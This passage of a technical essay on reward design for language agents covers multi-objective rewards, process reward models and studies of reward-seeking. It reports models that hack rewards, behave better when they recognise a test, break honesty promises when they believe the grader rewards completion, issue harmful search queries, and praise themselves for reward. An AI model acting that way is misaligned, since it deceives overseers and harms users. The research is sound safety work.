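If task success has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the weighted scores are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the compromise never has the highest score, even though neither of the other policies beats it on both objectives. If it had scored (0.6, 0.6), equal weights would have selected it. No choice of weights selects a policy that falls below the straight line between the extremes.

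A designer could also toss a coin before each trajectory to choose between the two extreme policies. Task success and safety would then each average 0.5, better than the compromise on both. But no single trajectory would be balanced, since half would be unsafe and the other half useless.

Suppose the designer judges by the worse of the two scores. The result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after that judgement.

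| Policy | Average scores (task, safety) | Worse of the two averages | Average of each trajectory's worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safety only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin toss is best if we average the returns before judging them, but the compromise is best if we judge each trajectory before averaging. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) calls the first criterion *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*. Scalarised expected return suits quantities that people can sensibly pool over many uses, such as computing costs. Expected scalarised return suits harms that a good result elsewhere does not repair. For example, if the agent opens one supplier's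 private file, leaving another supplier's file alone does nothing for the first supplier.

Maximising the weighted sum does not reliably produce the coin toss either. With equal weights, both extremes and every random mixture of them score 0.5, so an even mixture scores no better than the rest. Any other weights make one extreme the highest-scoring choice.

If the grader instead scores each trajectory by the lower of its task and safety scores, the compromise wins with 0.4, and the extremes earn 0. A scalar reward can therefore work where weighted sums fail, if the grader can combine the scores in another way after seeing the whole trajectory.

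### When a single number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a set of preferences must satisfy for a scalar Markovian reward to represent it. The preferences are over histories, and over gambles between histories. There are five conditions:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
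- Transitivity: preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

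If all five hold, a suitable reward exists, possibly with a discount that varies by step. If any one fails, none does.

The approval rule violates the last condition. Starting with Ana's approval makes Ben the better second choice, and starting with Ben's makes Ana better, so the first step reverses the preference instead of scaling it. Including the first approver in the state fixes this. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history. Each step's reward is then how much that step changes the value of the history so far.

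They warn that this requires complete memory, which many reinforcement learning systems lack. Graders for language agents often have complete memory of the recorded trajectory. Such a grader can check that two different people approved a payment, penalise a risky total, or return the lower of the task and safety scores. A score computed from the full record can therefore do much of what Skalse and Abate prove impossible for a step-by-step Markovian reward.

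Limits on averages are harder to express in a single objective. Suppose a company lets an agent breach privacy on at most 10% of invoices and wants to settle as many as possible within that limit. Policy P breaches privacy on 20% of invoices and settles 90%. Policy Q never breaches privacy and settles 60%. Only Q meets the limit, so the company must choose it. Now suppose half the invoices are of another kind, on which the agent never breaches privacy and settles 50%. Using P for the other half gives an overall breach rate of 10% and a settlement rate of 70%, while using Q gives 0% and 55%. Both now meet the limit, so the company prefers P because it settles more.

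This reversal breaks independence, so no fixed reward can reproduce the company's ranking in both situations. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. Whether the fault lies with the reward or the objective depends on the purpose of the limit. If the company has a quota for its whole workload, the reversal is correct and a fixed reward is inadequate. If each supplier's privacy matters, the reversal is a flaw in the quota, because harmless work elsewhere allows more breaches. A penalty for each breach would express that concern better, and a single numerical reward can include it.

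Strict priority for safety violates continuity, which requires some gamble between a safe success and an unsafe one to be exactly as good as a safe failure. Under strict priority, any chance of a breach makes the gamble worse. A large penalty for breaches approximates strict priority but still permits some risk. With 1 point for success and a penalty of 1,000 for a breach, the agent should accept a breach risk of up to 0.1% to turn certain failure into certain success. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty and can decide whether the risk it permits is small enough.

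The same distinction helps with an argument from biology. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have many drives, and that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They conclude that no single signal could combine such drives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) disagrees, because a fixed formula can combine many drives and the state can record which one is urgent. It attributes the difficulty to drives that act as survival limits to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. Having many objectives is therefore not in itself a reason to abandon a single number.

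Abel and colleagues provide direct evidence that a well-designed scalar reward can include caution. Their algorithm takes a small, fully known environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on a grid containing a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of them, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire favoured slightly different behaviour.

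That success depended on the designer knowing enough to specify both the environment and the acceptable behaviour. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a serious limitation for developers who train one agent in many environments.

A single number also has practical advantages. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of reward has had less to do with what rewards can express than with how easily algorithms can use them. Vamplew and colleagues give practical reasons to keep the scores separate for longer. An overseer can see which objective suffered and can change the priorities without guessing how an old total was made up. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against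 production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the right trade-off is unknown and ask a person, or shut down. They offer no experiment to support this design argument, which would apply even if one number could in principle express the right goal. They also concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers however many objectives it had.

### When the agent needs its scores after training

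An ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs a reward once it is in use. But if each trajectory is judged by something other than a weighted sum, the agent may still need one. Vamplew and Foale show that this can happen when the agent's best action depends on what it has already scored.

In one example, an agent's first step earns either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. It then chooses between an action that earns (4, 0) and one that earns (0, 4). The designer values each trajectory by the lower of its two totals. An agent that knows its first reward can always choose the opposite one and finish with (4, 4), which is worth 4. An agent that doesn't know its first reward will choose correctly only half the time. Its other trajectories are worth 0, so it averages 2.

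The usual solution is to add the running total of past rewards to the agent's state. The agent then needs those totals after deployment as well as during training. They are easy to get in a video game, but a robot's training rewards may have depended on thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that its users do not have. An office agent could face a similar problem if a judge scored its use of private data during training and the agent learned to adjust its behaviour to the running score. After deployment, the transcript would still show what the agent had done, but not necessarily how the judge would have scored it.

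A model that predicts the missing rewards can help, but only if the designer plans for it. In the example, such a model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which never occurs. An agent trained on true scores would not have seen that input, and it would still be unable to tell which objective was behind. In a second version of the example, the agent can also take a route that always earns (3, 3). This route is worth 3, which is less than the 4 available to an agent that sees its scores but more than the 2 otherwise available to one that does not. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the predicted rewards from the start if the true ones will be unavailable later, so that the agent can learn to take the reliable route.

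The running total is unnecessary if it is the same every time the agent reaches a given state. This is true in fully predictable environments and when all the reward arrives at the end. A designer who scores the whole trajectory once, using the lower of its task and safety scores, therefore doesn't need the running total, but the agent still gets only one score for the entire task.

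## Testing agents trained mainly on task success

The calculations so far show how training on task success can make an agent less safe, but not how often or how severely this happens in real models. To find out, a developer can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, before and during reinforcement learning and give each one the same safety tests. If safety scores drop from one checkpoint to the next, this suggests that the training between them made the model less safe.

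An agent can take harmful steps and still end with a refusal, so tests should score its intermediate actions as well as its final answer. A model may also behave well only because it believes a grader rewards good behaviour. Testers can detect this by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

Comparisons between checkpoints can mislead if later ones are better at recognising a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* discusses two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. That version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often as the other. Earlier work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that such awareness inflates safety scores. In Olmo, the preference training just before reinforcement learning sharply reduced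 these mentions, and reinforcement learning then increased them. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning therefore covers the stage in which awareness rises, so an unchanged safety score could hide a real decline in safety.

### Refusals held up, but safe searching did not

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia or the web. They used Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. All four models had already undergone instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The training questions were harmless, and the reward depended almost entirely on the answer and its format.

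| Result of the trajectory | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, wrong format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, correct format, right answer somewhere in the search results | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, correct format, right answer not in the search results | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0.1 |
| No answer, wrong format | 0 |

This reward doesn't depend on whether a search query is harmful. To test whether the search training made the models less safe, Yang and colleagues gave them 871 harmful requests before and after it. A judge scored how firmly each model refused, how harmless its whole response was, and how harmless each search query was. Two people checked the judge on 100 requests and mostly agreed with it, though they tended to give lower safety scores, so the judge may have understated the harm.

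In ordinary use, training changed refusal scores by no more than one point, leaving them at about 92 out of 100 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. The search-trained Qwen typically turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example by looking up the legal consequences of a crime instead of how to commit it. Llama had a higher refusal score, but after training it still sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when searching the web.

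Yang and colleagues then made the models search before they could write a refusal. The search-trained models' search safety was lower than that of the instruction-tuned models, by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. Refusal fell by at most 23.8%, so a test that scored only refusals would have missed most of the decline in safety. Forcing a search first also made the instruction-tuned models less safe, but by a smaller amount. In one example, the instruction-tuned Qwen made a safe search and stopped, while the search-trained version made three harmful searches, each about a different step of the crime. Search-trained models continued with harmful queries even when the testers had them refuse before searching.

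This probably happens because a query worded like the question tends to find the answer. Training on harmless questions rewards staying close to the request's wording, which produces a harmful query when the request is harmful. The measurements fit this explanation. With the trigger, the similarity between the request and the query rose from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on harmless questions rose while search safety under the trigger fell.

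GRPO did more damage than PPO on average. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same credit, a problem that theory predicts for end-of-task rewards. But their GRPO runs also allowed four searches per trajectory instead of two and used half the learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of credit assignment.

The study covers 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search system, with one training run for each. The results are consistent across combinations, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. How far they extend is less clear, because the study used one-sentence requests, a single kind of tool and no safety layers such as a commercial product might have.

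### A penalty on internal representations

Yang and colleagues also found a way to repair most of this damage during training, using the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They took the average difference between the states at the start of harmful and harmless searches as a direction in the space of hidden states. Shifting the original models' states along this direction changed their queries and, in the most effective settings, raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama. During ordinary search training, the models' states moved toward the harmful end, reaching about 2.5 times the original models' values by step 200.

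The repair subtracts a penalty from the task reward:

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d).

Here d is the harmful direction and h is the hidden state at the marker that opens a search, both scaled to length 1. A frozen copy of the original model computes h, so the policy can reduce the penalty only by writing different text before it searches, not by changing how it represents the same text. With the weight λ set to 16, a projection of 0.04, about the average the study reports, gives a penalty of 0.64, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

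With the penalty, search safety returned to the level of the original models within 200 steps, with little loss of accuracy. Calculating the penalty added 0.3% to the computing needed for each step. The training questions were all harmless, but about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side of the direction, which was enough for the penalty to work. Using a random direction instead never produced a penalty and did not improve safety.

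In another run, the designers trained the model only on harmful requests, with the penalty but no task reward. The model then stopped searching or sent a meaningless placeholder as its query, which is a known problem with using a safety score alone.

Yang and colleagues tested the repair only on the smallest Qwen model and on Llama, using the same trigger that had revealed the damage. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about the penalty.

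### Changing what the model believes is rewarded

Scoring a model's actions does not show whether it would act the same way if it expected a different reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Unlike a model that hacks its reward, a reward-seeker may do exactly what its designers intended as long as the grader rewards that behaviour.

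The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so a model could not just copy that behaviour.

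The researchers also had to rule out innocent explanations for a model adopting a programming style that its grader prefers. As OpenAI explains in a post on the method, the model may use the style to please the grader, but it may also infer that users like the style, or the style may simply be more salient after training. The documents therefore come in two versions. In one, the grader prefers the style and users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of the model on each version, using about 20 million tokens of documents per copy, and compare how often the copies use the style.

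Before using the method on other models, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model can finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

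| Checkpoint | Promises broken when taught that the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each version of the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The same trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 programming tests of harmless style choices. When the documents described conflicts among users, leadership and the law without mentioning the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training.

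The late checkpoint broke its promises about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. The large difference between the two copies therefore comes mostly from the other one, which became honest when it believed that honesty was rewarded. That copy would have scored well on an ordinary honesty test, which would not have shown that its honesty depended on this belief.

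These figures come from checkpoints without safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also depends on how well the models absorb the invented beliefs, and in some test environments the models seldom recalled them. The effect may not be universal, according to a replication posted on a forum. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. The two models and their training differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results.

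A model that learns to cheat a flawed grader may also behave badly elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Consistent with this, their own experiment found that training on reward hacking increased gpt-oss-120b's average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

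The MacDiarmid study also tested a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to permit the behaviour that the grader rewards. The model is then less likely to learn to associate earning the reward with breaking its instructions. This reduces the misaligned behaviour, but the model can still generalise in undesirable ways, and the flawed grader still rewards the hack.

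### How a behaviour spreads during training

The earlier invoice examples looked at single groups of trajectories. Over a whole run, many small updates accumulate, and a behaviour spreads if the trajectories that contain it have a positive average advantage. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this. Leaving out the noise, an update changes the probability p of a trajectory by

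Δp = η · p · f,

where η is the learning rate and f measures how strongly training favours the trajectory. Biologists use an equation of this form, called the replicator equation, to describe how successful variants spread through a population.

Suppose the invoice agent opens the unauthorised file in half its attempts. At the success rates calculated earlier, those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and attempts that take the permitted route succeed 51% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation gives average advantages of about +0.09 and −0.09. If f is the average advantage and η is 0.1, the share of attempts that open the file rises from 50% to 90% in about 120 updates. A difference of nine percentage points in success would be hard to notice in any one group, but it is enough to make the agent usually open the file.

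In the full equation, f also depends on how much an update on one trajectory changes the probability of another, including one that answers a different prompt. A habit learned from one kind of prompt can therefore carry over to another that the reward never covered, which helps explain how training on harmless questions could change the way Yang and colleagues' models responded to harmful ones.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that released Beam as an open model, describes a practical use of this idea. Its "behavior equation" estimates how training will change a behaviour's log-weight, a score that determines how likely the behaviour is relative to the alternatives. The estimated change is proportional to the behaviour's prevalence multiplied by its average advantage. For a behaviour found in one trajectory in 1,000 with an advantage of +1, this product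 is 0.001. For one found in half the trajectories with an advantage of only +0.01, it is 0.005, so the estimated change is five times as large despite the smaller advantage.

Designers can measure both quantities before reinforcement learning starts. Reflection did this for several reward functions and predicted whether each would amplify or suppress a given fault. It then used the predictions to design filters and reward changes to reduce faults such as unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates. Safety faults may be harder to predict than these faults of style because a rare one may not appear in the sample. Still, a designer who has already marked which sampled trajectories open the unauthorised file could use those trajectories to calculate the average advantage of a breach under each proposed reward.

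The prevalence term also means that training cannot reinforce good behaviour the model never tries. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions when it did not know the answer, but the model rarely did so. The company therefore first trained it on examples, about two thirds of which showed the model declining. Reinforcement learning then gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. Similarly, a reward for asking a colleague for the bank details cannot reinforce that behaviour if the invoice agent never asks.

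Reflection also saw a behaviour spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. In some of Beam's practice tasks, simulated customers left out information, so the agent had to ask follow-up questions. After this training, it asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection had to add two graders to the helpfulness reward for those conversations, one penalising unnecessary content and the other penalising answers that withheld content. Developers should therefore also run safety tests on tasks outside the training set.

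The Apollo Research framework mentioned earlier is called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo tested it on different training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Training in more environments favors general strategies over tricks that work in only one. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in one environment is reinforced about 100 times, while a strategy that works in all of them is reinforced 1,000 times. With 100 environments, the trick is reinforced only about 10 times, and the general strategy is still reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. But trying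 to do what users want is also a general strategy, so it would benefit from variety too. Which of the two spreads faster depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something users don't want.

### An experiment to separate the two faults

None of this evidence shows whether the damage came from rewarding the agent too rarely or from measuring too little of its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of training. The MacDiarmid study concerned a grader that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Reflection compared reward functions, but the faults it reports correcting this way were mostly stylistic.

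The penalty on internal representations comes closest to isolating one fault. It changed what the reward measured, while the agent still received one number for the whole trajectory, and safe searching recovered. Measuring more was therefore enough to repair the damage in that setting. This does not show that measuring too little caused the damage, because a safety penalty could also make up for harm caused by crude credit assignment. Yang and colleagues did not test giving the task reward more often instead of adding the penalty.

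A two-by-two experiment could separate the problems caused by sparse rewards from those caused by a single objective. A developer would train the same starting model four times on the same tasks, once for each combination of reward type (task only, or task and safety) and timing (at the end, or along the way).

The sparse and dense versions must add up to the same total. Otherwise the dense version would also change what the reward measures, for instance by giving partial credit that the sparse version lacks. In the dense version of the invoice task, the agent could earn a third of a point each for finding the invoice, matching it to the order and paying the right amount, and lose one point for opening the unauthorised file. The sparse version would give the sum of these after the last turn.

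The training algorithm must also use the timing of the rewards. Ordinary GRPO would add up the dense rewards and give every turn the same advantage, which would make the two versions identical. All four runs should instead score each turn by the total reward from that turn onwards. The table shows these scores for an agent that finds the invoice, opens the unauthorised file, matches the order and pays correctly. The algorithm would then subtract a baseline calculated the same way in every run.

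| Turn | Task only, at the end | Task only, along the way | Task and safety, at the end | Task and safety, along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the invoice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the unauthorised file | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Matches the order | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pays the right amount | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The dense task reward still gives the breach a positive score, because useful steps follow it. The sparse combined reward lowers the score of every turn equally. Only the dense combined reward gives the breach a lower score than all the other turns, although it also lowers the score for finding the invoice, which came before the breach.

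If the main fault is that the reward measures too little, the two runs with a safety reward should have few breaches and the two without it should have many. If the main fault is the reward's timing, the dense task reward should reduce breaches even without a safety reward. If safety rewards work well only when they arrive close to the harmful step, the dense combined run should have far fewer breaches than the other three.

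To keep grading errors out of the comparison, the designer should record breaches with a rule, such as a log of file permissions, rather than a judge. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a single run could be unusual. Five seeds per version would mean 20 runs, only four more than Yang and colleagues carried out. About 200 test tasks per run would usually be enough to distinguish a breach rate of 10% from one of 20%.

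The designer should compare the runs at equal task success as well as after equal amounts of training, since an agent that has learned little may commit few breaches only because it gets little done. The tests should include harmless tasks to catch agents that avoid breaches by refusing to work. The designer should also repeat the three checks used above: comparing each checkpoint with the starting model, scoring every tool call, and changing what the model believes its grader rewards.

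## Scoring the steps

The dense reward in this proposed experiment is easy to write because a program can check each of the invoice task's three parts. Many tasks have no such list of parts, so a developer who wants a process reward needs another way to score intermediate steps. The developer can ask people to score each step, measure how often the policy succeeds from that step, use a model trained on final results, or write a program that checks some property of the step.

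There is good evidence that step scores help pick the best of many finished answers. The evidence that they make a good training reward is more mixed, and much of it concerns mathematics rather than agents.

### Labels from people

A *process reward model* predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which takes a question and a complete response and predicts whether the final answer is correct.

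In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems to train a process reward model. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step. Labelling up to that point takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, since a labeller who cannot check the answer has to look for the first mistake anyway.

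The reward model reads the problem and the solution up to the end of step t, then outputs p_t, its probability that the step is correct. If y_t is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for one labelled incorrect, training minimises

L = − Σ_t [ y_t · log p_t + (1 − y_t) · log(1 − p_t) ].

Suppose the labels for three steps are correct, correct and incorrect, and the model gives the steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.69. If the model had given the third step 0.9, that step would have added 2.30 instead of 0.36. An outcome reward model can use the same loss, but then every step in a solution gets the same label, based only on the final answer.

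Human labels are expensive because the labeller has to understand the task. Lightman and colleagues made each labeller pass a 30-question test before starting. They also chose which solutions to label, favouring wrong ones that their current reward model rated highly. They estimate that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

### Counting successful continuations

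A developer can score a step without human labels by having the policy continue from it several times and counting the successes. Suppose the invoice agent has just obtained the supplier's bank details. The developer saves the state of the environment and has the policy finish the task eight times from there. Six continuations pay the right amount, so the step scores 6/8 = 0.75. The developer uses 0.75 as y_t in the loss above to train a reward model, which can then predict the scores of new steps without further continuations.

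This suits agents because people often cannot say whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this point about work extending process reward models from mathematics to agents, where developers have to estimate an action's quality from the eventual outcome.

Eight continuations give a rough estimate. Six successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 93%. Measuring what the step contributed is harder because it requires a second estimate from just before the step. If four of eight continuations succeed from that earlier point, the step appears to have raised the chance of success by 0.25, but the standard error of that difference is 0.23. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 175 continuations from each point.

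The computation required also rises quickly with the length of the task. Running eight continuations after every turn but the last of a 30-turn trajectory takes 3,480 extra turns. Two continuations from the same point are not always comparable, because feeding the same text back into a model does not exactly restore its internal state. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results vary on their own.

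*AgentPRM* (Xi and colleagues, 2025), a process reward model for agents, uses a different estimate. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using temporal-difference estimation to score an action by its promise and its progress toward the goal. Temporal-difference estimation generally moves the score at one step toward the score at the next, so information about the result spreads backwards over many trajectories. If the model predicts a 50% chance of success before a turn and 75% after it, training raises the earlier prediction a little. The developer doesn't need to run separate continuations from every turn, but early scores depend on later predictions, which may be wrong.

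Zhang warns that scores from process reward models and judges are only proxies for a step's effect until someone checks them against real continuations or interventions. A developer could therefore run a limited number of continuations from a sample of steps and use the results to test a scorer that needs less compute.

### Reading step scores from a model trained on outcomes

A model trained only on final results can still score individual steps. After each step, the developer uses it to estimate how likely the solution is to end correctly, and treats a sudden drop as a sign of a mistake.

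Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that a reward model trained on outcome labels judged individual steps surprisingly well in primary-school mathematics. It agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

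For agents, a harmful step can make success more likely. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a system that manipulates its users into reporting higher satisfaction. Training an outcome reward model on final results would not teach it to lower its prediction at such a step. Other methods assign credit to turns based on the final result, without training a scorer on labelled steps.

### Picking answers compared with training a policy

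A reward model can pick the best of many answers from a fixed policy, or it can supply the reward for training the policy. Uesato and colleagues tested both uses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions, then improved it by expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy makes many attempts, a grader picks the good ones and the policy learns to imitate them.

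| Training | Error rate with one answer | Error rate after picking from 96 answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.1% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for correct final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

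The process reward model picked the answers in the last row, and an outcome reward model picked those in the other rows. The last column describes the picked answers.

When the policy gives only one answer, its error rate shows the effect of training alone. On this measure, training with the process reward model was barely better than training on final-answer checks and worse than training with the outcome reward model. The process reward model did better at picking answers. When it picked from the answers of a policy trained only by imitation, it reduced the error rate to 14.1% and the share of correct answers with a wrong step to 3.5%.

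This is not a clean test of step labels as a training reward, because the process reward model was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. Expert iteration also used this model differently, choosing the best of 96 candidates at every step instead of the best of 96 full solutions. The differences in the last column are too small to mean much, since raters examined only 200 solutions per policy.

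The difference was clearer among policies that had not learned to imitate worked solutions. After training on final answers alone, 12.4% of their correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 5.5% after training with an outcome reward model. One correct answer included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

Lightman and colleagues used more labels and harder problems, but they did no reinforcement learning. A fixed generator based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The process reward model's choice was right on 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 solutions, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

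The two reward models in these tests were trained on different solutions, so the difference in their results could come from the type of label or the choice of data. To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. The researchers think the earlier study found a near tie because it compared a small number of step labels with a much larger number of outcome labels.

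None of this shows how the reward model would perform in training. Picking from a larger pool is already a harder test of a reward model, because the pool contains more wrong answers that the model might overrate. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate as the pool grew, while the process reward model did not. Reinforcement learning is a harder test still, because it can change the policy to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, including mistakes that the fixed generator would hardly ever make.

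### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. General reasoning does not divide neatly into small steps, and individual steps are difficult to check. A process reward model would also have needed its own retraining system. Finally, DeepSeek had seen reward hacking with trained reward models, which *DeepSeek-R1* says become easier to exploit as training progresses.

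Steps are easier to define for agents, because each turn can count as one. Judging a step is probably harder, since a search that finds nothing may still have been worth making. The reward model can still be hacked, and retraining it is likely to matter at least as much, because a changing policy keeps reaching situations that an old reward model has not seen.

Wang and colleagues try to keep the scorer up to date by making it part of the policy. In their method, Self-Guide, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment scores 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. The training system adds these scores to the task reward.

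An agent could exploit this by praising itself. Constant praise over 30 turns would earn 3 points, while completing the task would earn 1. Wang and colleagues therefore give the assessments no weight for the first 40 training steps, raise the weight to 1 over the next 10, hold it there for 20, and then reduce it toward 0 over the last 10. They warn that keeping these rewards indefinitely would pull the policy away from the real task.

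They tested Self-Guide with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on simulated household tasks, science experiments and shopping.

| Success rate | Household tasks | Science experiments | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 86.7% | 59.3% | 71.9% |
| Agent writes assessments, but they earn no reward | 91.4% | 62.6% | 77.3% |
| Assessments also earn a reward | 96.9% | 65.0% | 78.1% |

The full method raised success by about 7 percentage points on average, but more than half of that came from having the agent write the assessments. Rewarding those assessments added about 3 points on average, but less than 1 on shopping. The reward did not solve credit assignment, because the training system added up each trajectory's scores and gave every token the same advantage.

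### Adding, multiplying or taking the minimum

A method that scores each step but updates on one number per trajectory has to combine the scores. Adding them favours long trajectories. Three steps that score 0.9 each add up to 2.7, while nine such steps and a bad one that scores 0.1 add up to 8.2, so the longer trajectory gets the higher total despite its mistake. A policy trained on the sum could learn to pad its work with easy, correct steps.

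Taking the minimum removes this incentive. The short trajectory scores 0.9 and the one with the mistake scores 0.1, and adding steps can't raise either score. Multiplying the scores also penalises the mistake, but it lowers the score of long solutions even when every step is good. For ten steps that each score 0.9, the product is 0.35 and the minimum is 0.9.

Using the lowest step score as the overall score ignores differences among all the other steps, and a single error by the reward model can decide the result. An agent that corrects a mistake still keeps the low score, which is reasonable for a wrong payment but not for a misspelled search.

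Lightman and colleagues compared the product of the step scores with the minimum and found little difference. The product led to the right answer on 78.2% of problems and the minimum on 77.6%, a gap of three problems out of 500. They used the scores to choose among finished solutions, so the policy could not respond by padding its solutions. The argument for using the minimum as a training reward depends mainly on the incentives described here.

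### Checking tool calls with a program

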